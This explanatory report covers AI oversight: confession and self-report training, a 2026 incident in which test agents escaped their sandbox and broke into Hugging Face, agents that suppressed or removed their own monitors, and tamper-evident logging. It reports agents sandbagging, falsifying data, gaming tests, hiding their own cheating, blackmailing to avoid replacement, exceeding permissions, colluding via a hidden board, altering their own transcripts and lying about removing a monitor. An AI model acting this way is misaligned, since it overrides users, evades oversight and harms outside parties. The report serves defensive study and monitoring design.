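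In a separate experiment, the researchers used a weak judge to train both the answers and the confessions, on tasks like the letter with the counted sentences. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers, so the judge became worse at recognising violations. The confessions, however, became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted to nearly all of its violations. It could have fooled the judge in its confessions too, but admitting the wrong word count was easier, and the judge could confirm the error once it was pointed out. This is the best evidence for the method, although a word count is unusually easy to check.

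After readers asked how much of this was due to training, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat improved training run. Another model classified each confession as clearly admitting the misconduct, mentioning it in passing, expressing uncertainty, omitting it or denying it. When the model had misbehaved, training produced more clear admissions, mostly replacing expressions of uncertainty. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even before training it rarely reported misconduct that hadn't happened.

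After training, the model was less likely to confess fully in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In the test, it learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers to stay below that score. When it failed to confess fully, it usually admitted that its answers were wrong but not that it had been trying to stay below 50%. A reader could easily mistake such a confession for an admission of ordinary errors.

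Training may have made the confessions more thorough rather than more honest. The researchers examined failed confessions from the model before this training and found no deliberate omissions, so there was little dishonesty for the training to remove. A stronger test would be to take a model that lies in its confessions and check whether training stops it from lying.

Astra's behaviour shows why that test would be useful. Apollo Research, which examines models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the testers asked ordinary follow-up questions about the data, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or did not correct them. In those cases it hid its misconduct, although the testers had not requested a trained confession.

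### What the model misses and the judge cannot check

A model cannot confess to something it does not recognise as wrong. OpenAI found that this explained nearly all the missed confessions. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. The agent in the fruit-fly lab, which used one fly to represent the whole group, might have reported in good faith that it had followed every instruction if it did not know that the lab expected an average across flies.

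Recognition is a smaller problem when the cheating is blatant. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a test that they could pass only by breaking the written specification. In 454 of the 467 runs in which agents cheated (97%), their reasoning showed that they knew about the conflict, and in about a third they called their approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. What they told the user varied widely between models. Some mentioned the special case but gave it a neutral name, such as a "compatibility value", which did not reveal that the code broke the specification. Two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never cheated in 240 runs and told the user about the conflict in 238 of them.

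The conflict was easy to notice, so the 97% figure does not apply to subtle errors. But it suggests that confession training could improve reports of obvious cheating, since the agents had the relevant information and often withheld it.

The judge has a similar weakness, because it can reward honest confessions only if it can tell them from false ones. Barak and colleagues reply that judging a confession is easier than judging the original answer. Finding every possible fault in a long program is hard, but a model that confesses can point the judge to the line where it cheated. The model should be able to offer better evidence when its misconduct was more deliberate.

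This makes a true admission more likely to be accepted, but does not help the judge to see through a denial. Suppose that a violation is so subtle that a denial passes 99% of the time. An honest explanation is complicated, and the judge wrongly rejects it 5% of the time. Denial then earns 0.99 points on average and honesty 0.95, even though confessing costs nothing. The researchers have said that they are exploring judges with more computing time than the model, and heavy penalties for omissions. In this example, the penalty for a denial that the judge sees through would have to be more than four times the reward, since

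0.99 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.95.

The fine would have to be even larger for subtler violations. That could be a problem, because Wang and colleagues found that rare, heavy fines were a poor way to train a small model.

Confessions are also limited by their format. The model is asked about its instructions, so a confession may not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a chain of thought can include anything. When Barak and colleagues gave monitors the confession instead of the chain of thought, the monitors often did worse. Many of these tests were about whether a hint had influenced an answer, which confession training does not cover. But confessions also worked when the model had answered without any chain of thought, which makes them more useful for a model like Astra that writes little reasoning. Barak and colleagues think a confessing model may also be able to draw on internal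 reasoning that it never wrote down, but they have not yet measured how much this helps.

Developers can also train a model not to confess. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers gave each of several copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained the copies to keep it secret. The copies confessed less often, even when asked questions they had not seen in training. Someone who tampered with a model could train it in the same way.

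Confessions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes questioning a control model with no implanted hidden behaviour. In one answer, the model "confessed" to specific, sinister-sounding goals, and the question largely determined the details. Qing officials also had to deal with false confessions, but those were made under pressure, while a leading question was enough to produce this one. OpenAI's request for a list of instructions is less suggestive than a question about secret goals, but an investigator should still look for corroboration in the log before acting on a model's admission.

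### Signalling misconduct as it happens

A confession comes after the answer, when an agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) instead trained agents to report misbehavior as it happens. Their method, which they call self-incrimination, teaches an agent to call a tool named report_scheming whenever it covertly works against its user.

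Lee and colleagues built 45 artificial work settings in which they told an agent to complete a user's task while secretly pursuing another. A labelling model that was told about the secret task identified each step that served it, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool alongside that step. They then trained each model on about 400 pairs of contrasting examples. They wanted to create a habit so strong that it would be hard for an agent to misbehave without also reporting itself, rather than to make the agents more honest or change their goals. They took the idea from jailbreaks, prompts that exploit a model's tendency to continue a pattern even when it has been trained not to.

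The evaluation covered GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 15 new settings involving coding, system administration and office work. Runs in these settings were about twice as long as those in training. The main measure was the share of runs in which the agent completed its secret task without being detected.

| Model | Undetected before training | Undetected after training |
|---|---|---|
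| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

These figures, like OpenAI's 4.4%, are shares of all runs. After the training, the agents succeeded at their secret tasks about as often as before, so GPT-4.1 failed to report at most about one in nine of its successes.

The agents almost never reported themselves when they had done nothing wrong, which is a considerable advantage because false alarms can easily outnumber true ones when misconduct is rare. The researchers compared the method with a separate GPT-4.1 monitor, which they allowed to flag 5% of innocent runs. The monitor missed between 38% and 46% of the attacks that the agents themselves reported. Self-incrimination did especially well when each step looked harmless, for example when an agent repeatedly chose expensive flights to favour one seller. The monitor did as well or better when a single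 action, such as downloading malicious software, revealed the misconduct.

Training an agent to ignore harmful instructions also reduced undetected attacks, but the agent learned to ignore harmless instructions that looked like side tasks too. It followed 97% of these before the training and 4% after. Self-incrimination training avoided this problem because it did not teach the agent to refuse anything.

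The researchers then gave GPT-5 full details of how each defence worked and used it to rewrite the agents' instructions to defeat that defence. No single defence withstood these attacks. Agents reported themselves less often when the instructions presented the secret task as routine compliance work, again failing to recognise the misconduct. Monitors were less effective when the agent mixed harmful steps with many ordinary ones. Using both methods gave the lowest rates of undetected success because they tended to fail on different attacks.

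In most of these tests, the researchers told the agents to misbehave. An agent that chooses to misbehave may be different, so Lee and colleagues also put agents in charge of a company's email. Each agent discovered that an executive wanted to replace it, and it could stop him by blackmail, by leaking confidential information or by cancelling an emergency rescue, though nobody told it to do so. Agents trained only on instructed misconduct still reported themselves in these scenarios, and did so more reliably when trained on more examples. However, the scenarios were artificial and all three models are much less capable than Astra, so it is unclear whether a model with as much control over what it writes as Astra has would still report itself.

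## Reading agent logs after the 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of the agents is known to have alerted a person, so investigators had to reconstruct the intrusion from logs. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to measure its models' full abilities. It meant the agents to work alone and offline, but many found a way to leave each other messages on an internal server, and some reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13, agents entered Hugging Face's production systems and obtained credentials and some private data.

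### How OpenAI noticed

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem weeks earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. In late May, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. On June 27, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the server, and this time the responders found that someone had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its cyber tests on July 7.

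The leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these events among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Responders had been able to identify what the agents were doing from the logs in June, so their mistake was not taking it seriously enough.

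On July 16, Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to another ExploitGym run, and it began examining files that agents had stored with an outside service. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported the credentials on July 20, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on July 21.

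In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account. This was strong corroboration because the two companies had kept separate records. But it came nine days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI believes its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, such monitoring focused on employees' use of coding agents and largely left out research tests. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their actions, but OpenAI expanded the monitor after it knew what to look for. The June alert also shows that a warning is of little use if the people who receive it let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

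### What the investigators had to read

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research works on controlling them. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own report.

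The researchers had a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and the researchers reassembled the entries into more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens, so even if each transcript were only that long, reading them all would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. METR therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. METR took no payment for the work.

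OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much this missed, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of these to a transcript. OpenAI traced three more with a closer search and, after a larger test, estimated that the selection contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

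OpenAI then searched all ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 for the board's address and found 1,196 that contained it. When METR repeated its test with these included, it found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a probable author for six more. METR concluded that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true figure could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

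This check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records. If a message is on the board but no transcript shows an agent writing it, a transcript is missing or incomplete. The researchers could not have discovered that records were missing by rereading the 285 transcripts more carefully.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but not for the actions in between, so it was hard to tell which of several hundred agents had done something first. METR looked for moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times of the actions between those moments. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was off by about nine hours.

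### Counting the agents

METR reports that roughly 1,200 agents took part in the message board and roughly 700 in the attack. The first number probably comes from the text search, which returned 1,196 transcripts. Anyone with the same files could repeat the search and get the same result, but it would also include agents that only read the board.

Counting the attackers required more judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections and listed any entry in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly intended to help an attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. Under this definition, an agent that briefly looked for a password counts the same as one that ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so a stricter definition would give a lower number.

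The share of agents that joined also depends on which agents are counted. Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) joined. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. The higher figure better measures how readily agents took part when they had the opportunity, since some of the 1,200 were not active at the time. Neither figure describes OpenAI's agents in general, because most of the tens of thousands the company had launched never appeared on the board.

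Agents were much more likely to use the board if they had a task they could not solve. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

### Inferring motive

METR concluded that most agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, meaning the program that would decide whether they had passed the test. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and may not even have considered this cheating. OpenAI's technical report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

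The best evidence for this is that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the expected answer to any of their tasks. They did not submit these answers, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, but an agent that believed it did had little use for an answer key and good reason to study the scorer. The agents' messages about this belief date from before the attack, so they were not making up a justification afterwards.

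METR also had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. An agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
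| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the most common motives, so these labels do not show which mattered more. When Sol had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check the labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Agents that started the attack or joined late may also have had different motives from those that joined in the busiest hour.

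There is clearer evidence that agents knew they were doing something OpenAI had not authorised. One wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that agents often wrote such things, though it based this on only 10 to 30 transcripts. Hugging Face could not have learned what the agents knew from records of their actions alone. A Hugging Face employee who helped write its reconstruction told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but the agent could still have known it had no permission to be there.

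### What they could not establish

The researchers relied on Sol to read the logs, and Sol made mistakes. One copy left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the copy of Sol that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, thought the first might have made it sound too serious, because other agents on the board had approved the action.

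Sol had also taken part in the events it was analysing, as 122 of the 1,196 transcripts came from copies of it. METR did not catch Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had. Wang and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in scoring models, which rated answers from related models slightly too high. Having another company's model read some of the transcripts would have provided a more independent check.

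The results also depended on what the researchers searched for. Their first search for deception did not find the false entries that some agents had added to their own transcripts. A later search specifically for tampering found at least 96 transcripts with such entries, all apparently small tests. METR could not rule out that subtler ones remained.

The researchers cannot tell from the records why a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stopped at the same time early on July 12. They think something outside the agents ended the runs, so it is unclear what the agents would have done with more time.

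OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR had wanted such investigations to examine whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI examined this question itself by reviewing millions of runs. It found that cheating had become more common during the training that led to the main model, and that unauthorised communication between agents had become more serious. METR did not check these findings.

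OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though the researchers say the report notes any important removals. They also say they knew while drafting that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their wording and redactions. METR stands by its conclusions, but its report is probably less blunt than one by investigators who could demand access.

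### The transcripts that Anthropic missed

Anthropic had similar incidents and used AI agents to search 141,000 evaluation transcripts for them, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose its findings quickly. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the search found three incidents and missed a fourth. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that, it turned out, also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

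The fourth incident happened in January. Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a hacking exercise when it accidentally made its target unreachable and could no longer complete the task. It recognised this and tried to stop, but a configuration error in the test prevented it. It then gained administrator access to an outside party's machine, collected more credentials and changed settings, stopping only when it ran out of tokens. Anthropic considers the four incidents serious but does not think they show a new kind of misalignment.

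Overlooking a whole set of transcripts is worse than overlooking the same number at random. A search that misses 1% of transcripts at random still has a 99% chance of including the one that contains a given incident, but a search that leaves out a particular set has no chance of finding anything in it. The omitted transcripts may also be unusual. In this case, Anthropic had apparently not realised that the tests had internet access, which made their transcripts more likely than most to contain a real intrusion.

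Repeating the search might well have missed the same transcripts. The gap was discovered when Anthropic had to compile the files for someone else. A company could routinely look for such gaps by comparing the transcripts it has searched with an independent list of the tests it has run, such as its scheduling or billing records for computing.

### What a clean sample shows

A company could instead read a random sample of its transcripts with great care. Suppose that reviewers choose 3,000 at random and find no incidents. If the true incident rate is p, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% when

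p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

If reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 transcripts and find no incidents, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, a sample of that size would contain no incidents less than one time in 20. In a collection of 141,000 transcripts, a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 141 incidents.

If the collection contained only four incidents, each in a different transcript, a random sample of 3,000 transcripts would have about an 8% chance of including at least one. Reviewers would have to read about 74,000 transcripts, more than half the collection, for a 95% chance of finding any. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to look for something this rare, and Anthropic's decision to search everything was reasonable.

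The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every incident they read. If they recognise only half, the upper bound doubles to 0.2%, or about 280 incidents. The bound applies only to the collection they sampled, so finding no incidents in the sample would not have shown whether there were any in transcripts missing from Anthropic's list.

Sampling works much better for common behaviour. METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 2.4% of them. A random sample of 200 transcripts would then include about five of these agents, with a 99% chance of including at least one. OpenAI could probably have found out how widely agents used the message board by having a model read a few hundred transcripts and a person check its findings.

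Reviewers can also combine an automated search with random sampling. After the search flags suspicious transcripts, they read a random selection of the rest and use any incidents they find there to estimate how many the search missed.

### Routine review and planted examples

AI companies also routinely review the work of their internal agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the research organisation GovAI, describes how human reviewers look at activity that an AI monitor has flagged and decide whether it is a real concern and what to do. Because this review is "offline", meaning it happens after the agent has acted, it cannot stop the action it detects, but it can limit further damage or reveal a pattern.

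The monitor also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of clean transcripts, a collection of 141,000 would produce about 1,400 false alarms. Further filters can reduce these to a manageable number, but they may discard real cases of misconduct.

OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. Since the testers know which transcripts are bad, they can count how many the monitor catches. They do not know how much misconduct ordinary transcripts contain.

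GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot judge how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring works overall from what the companies publish. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which would be easy if employees noticed only obvious misconduct. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

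The missing numbers could make a large difference. The rates below are invented, and each applies to the attacks left after the stage above it.

| Stage | Share that gets through | Attacks left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 80% | 80 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 72 |
| Later filters pass it to a reviewer | 70% | 50 |
| The reviewer escalates it | 80% | 40 |

A company with these results could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of attacks, even though its staff would act on only 40%. GovAI therefore recommends that companies publish the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. Outsiders could use these figures, along with the monitor's detection rate, to see at which stage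 attacks are missed.

OpenAI's problems in June and July occurred at the first and last of these stages. Its chain-of-thought monitoring did not generally cover research tests, and when a different security tool raised an alarm, the responders did not stop the test. Neither problem would have shown up in the monitor's detection rate.

GovAI points out that synthetic attacks also need to resemble real ones. Test writers may produce obvious sabotage, while a real agent might spread its misconduct over thousands of ordinary steps. If a company gives the synthetic examples directly to the monitor, the test cannot show that some transcripts never reach the monitor. To have a chance of catching a gap like Anthropic's, the company would have to add the examples where it first stores its transcripts.

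### Traces on public websites

Researchers discovered some of the agents' activity without access to company logs. Soon after OpenAI and METR published their reports, Reuters reported that researchers had found messages from thousands of AI agents on an abandoned German wiki. The agents, which the researchers believed were OpenAI's, had used the wiki to exchange answers during a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, then gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere. Within hours he was sharing more sites. He belongs to a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class.

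Most of these finds consist of a few posts, and many have no independent confirmation. Searching for known names and phrases will also miss agents that used different ones. The volunteers could read the messages but usually could not tell which company had run the agents. The researchers who had reported the German wiki added ten more sites to their account, but by then OpenAI had acknowledged only the wiki.

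OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing the most harmful activity first and was also looking at less serious, spam-like behaviour. This is a sensible order for limiting damage, but outsiders may first learn of minor incidents from people who happen to find them. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers behind the wiki report, told Axios that OpenAI should have disclosed the activity immediately.

Later in September, Mother Jones, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards. The figure came from unnamed sources, who said most were not public and not known to have caused tangible harm. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the companies count as an incident, since the term could cover both a stray comment on a wiki and a break-in. The companies could settle some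 of the volunteers' questions by searching their transcripts for the public messages, as METR did with the messages on OpenAI's internal board.

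## Agents that weakened their own monitoring, and how logs are protected

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face intrusion because most of the agents' transcripts had survived. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI published a disclosure on its Alignment Research Blog on October 20, 2026, describing two incidents in which agents had weakened the monitoring that such investigations depend on. Both agents were doing routine coding for OpenAI staff.

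### Alerts that reached nobody

On October 3, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employee feedback from Slack, a workplace chat program, into test tasks for AI models. The researcher also told it not to send any messages, to guard against leaks, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). The software included a misalignment monitor, which looks for signs that a model is acting against its developers' wishes. The work stopped when this monitor could not save its reasons for flagging something. The researcher told the agent to change the storage location and try again, and the agent gave the repair to a subagent.

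The agents then considered whether the ban on messages also covered the monitor's automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. The main agent at first thought it did not, and the subagent agreed and warned against silencing the alerts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. The main agent later changed its mind and had the subagent suppress them. The monitor continued to save its findings, but no person received an alert. The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but omitted that the alerts had been suppressed.

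SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that the agent applied the ban to the alerts 82 messages after receiving it, but according to Mynavi News, 82 was the number of messages the agent had processed. If SMARTmania is right, the mistake is stranger, because the agent applied an instruction about a Slack search to a repair that came up much later.

### A missing monitor and a false denial

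On October 6, a user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the existing tools. Another agent had told Astra never to disable the program's monitor, even temporarily. Astra loosened the instruction when it passed the job to a subagent, asking for monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code. The reference code did not set up a monitor, and Astra treated that as a reason to remove the user's. The OpenAI researcher Marcus Williams explained this in a post quoted by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

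The agents also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that required it to be absent. After that, even an accurate report that all tests had passed could have misled the user. The user would have had to read the changed test to discover the problem.

Astra reported that the work was finished and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked about it, Astra replied, "I did not remove an enabled monitor from it," according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. OpenAI calls this false. Mynavi News reports that Astra had recognised that the new code would leave out monitoring and had viewed the result favourably. So even if the word "enabled" narrowed the claim, the denial is harder to excuse than those in the module-shadowing experiment, where the agents may not have known that the planted code had run.

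### Which records survived

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes Astra as removing its own monitor. But OpenAI's wording, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), suggests that the monitor belonged to the program Astra was migrating. OpenAI monitors its coding tool, Codex, separately, in the service that handles requests to the model. SMARTmania reports that agents cannot reach this service.

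In the Sol case, the monitor's findings survived but the alerts were lost. In the Astra case, the program lost the monitor that would have recorded its later behaviour. OpenAI could still describe what the agents had considered and told each other, so the records of both coding sessions presumably also survived.

OpenAI detected both incidents on the day they happened, according to Mynavi News, but how it did so is less clear. Only TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* reports that researchers noticed the missing monitor before they questioned Astra. TechRadar also reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the models involved because they were too weak, which is probably a misunderstanding of an exemption for models such as GPT-6 Luna. Because of that exemption, some evaluations legitimately run without a monitor, so a missing one does not always look like a fault.

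OpenAI did not give either incident its highest severity rating, P0, the only rating that immediately pages the security team. No automatic system stopped either run. OpenAI had also seen several earlier cases in which agents launched new deployments with monitoring switched off. It was still monitoring those agents, but not the deployments they had launched.

The October 20 disclosure came a month after OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The disclosure came 12 weekdays after the Sol incident and ten after the Astra incident. OpenAI still decides which cases to publish, and it warns that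 the reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

### Persistence or evasion

OpenAI says it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation" but is considering two possibilities. One is what it calls "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent keeps working to finish its task and removes safeguards along the way, perhaps without understanding what they are for. The other is a tendency to evade misalignment monitoring in particular and to find reasons that seem to justify doing so.

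Over-persistence fits the Astra case fairly well up to the denial, since removing the monitor made the program match the reference. It fits the Sol case less well, because the fault was in the storage and it's hard to see why repairing it required silencing the alerts. Both agents also considered keeping the safeguards, then read an unclear instruction in the way that weakened the safeguards.

That suspicious-looking pattern could result from how incidents come to light. When an agent reads an unclear instruction as a reason to keep its monitor, there is no incident for OpenAI to disclose. The two published cases therefore can't show how agents usually read unclear instructions. The denial doesn't settle the question either, because an agent might deny a mistake to get its work accepted, whatever caused the mistake.

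OpenAI plans to build paired evaluations to distinguish between the explanations. A pair could be two migration tasks that are identical except that the reference code lacks, for example, a monitor in one and a backup routine in the other. If agents removed the monitor in 30 of 100 runs and the backup routine in 28, over-persistence would be the better explanation. If they removed the backup routine in only five, OpenAI would have good evidence of a problem specific to monitoring. OpenAI also plans to rerun agents from the same point in a session to see whether a decision was a fluke, and to examine the models' internal activity.

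In the meantime, OpenAI has specifically instructed Auto-Review, an automatic reviewer that it requires for all internal use of Codex, to block attempts to disable misalignment monitoring. Auto-Review was already supposed to block attempts to get around security measures, but that more general instruction was apparently not enough.

OpenAI is also developing a rule that every category of workload must have a monitoring safety case, an evidence-based argument that its monitoring is adequate. A system would automatically terminate workloads that did not meet the rule. This should be the stronger remedy because it does not require a reviewer to recognise what an agent is trying to do. The system would stop a program that lacked its required monitor, whether an agent had removed the monitor on purpose or by mistake. The rule would still miss a workload that someone had wrongly placed in an exempt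 category.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A preprint from autumn 2026 found that AI agents can alter their own traces. The Indian Express reports a separate finding from October that agents had erased records or made them inaccessible to hide their hacking.

The first protection is to have a separate program write the log, using an account that the agent cannot control. When the agent asks to open a file, this program records the request, carries it out, records the result and passes it back. The agent has no permission to change the log, even though it may have permission to delete the file. On October 16, three US agencies issued voluntary guidance recommending a similar arrangement for network traffic, according to The Vanguard USA. They urged developers to route any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway, whose records would remain even if an agent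 wiped its own machine.

Such a log covers only what passes through the program that writes it. The service behind Codex handles every request to the model, but if an agent launches another program that runs by itself for a week, the service may record nothing after the launch. That program needs its own logging, which was missing from the unmonitored deployments that agents had launched.

Alerts need protection too. In the Sol case, the findings were stored, but the agents could change whether anyone was alerted to them. A security team can have each monitor send a harmless test alert every hour and investigate whenever one fails to arrive. If test alerts had taken the same route as the real ones, the team would have noticed within about an hour that alerts had stopped arriving on October 3.

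A second protection is append-only storage, where entries can be added and read but not changed or deleted. It guards against an agent that gains ordinary access to the log and against an employee who wants to remove something embarrassing. An administrator may be able to turn the restriction off, and so may an agent that steals the administrator's password. Some storage services prevent even administrators from deleting an entry before a set date, but the company could still stop using the service and present a different log as the original.

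For this reason, it helps to separate custody, so that nobody who can act on a system can also rewrite the record of those actions. One team runs the agent, another keeps the log, and a custodian outside the company holds a single number that would reveal a later change to the log. The custodian does not need a copy of the log itself.

### A chain of five entries

The number comes from a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a value of fixed length. In a hash chain, the value for each entry depends on the entry itself and on the value before it:

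h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its value and H is the hash function. Each value therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

As an illustration, a toy function multiplies the previous value by 37, adds the number of letters in the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 1. The first entry below has 15 letters, so its value is 37 × 1 + 15 = 52. The second has 21 letters, and 37 × 52 + 21 = 1,945, so its value is 945. In the last column, someone has changed entry 3 from "Removes the monitor" to "Keeps the monitor" and recalculated the rest.

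| Entry | Letters | Original value | Value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the project | 15 | 52 | 52 |
| 2. Reads the reference code | 21 | 945 | 945 |
| 3. Removes the monitor | 17, then 15 | 982 | 980 |
| 4. Runs the tests | 12 | 346 | 272 |
| 5. Reports completion | 17 | 819 | 81 |

Suppose the company gave the value 819 to an outside custodian right after entry 5. If the forger changes entry 3 but leaves the stored values alone, anyone who repeats the calculation gets 980 where the log has 982. If the forger also recalculates the last three values, the log is consistent again, but its last value is 81 and the custodian has 819. The investigator then knows that someone changed the log after the deposit.

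The investigator cannot tell from the last value alone which entry changed. If the custodian also had the value after entry 2, that value would still match, and the investigator could conclude that the change came later. The investigator could also use the deposited values to detect that a forger had cut off the last two entries, because the shortened log would end in 982.

The toy function is easy to defeat. A forger could replace "Removes the monitor" with "Retains monitoring", which also has 17 letters, and the log would still end in 819. A real log uses a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, whose output depends on every character and has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same output.

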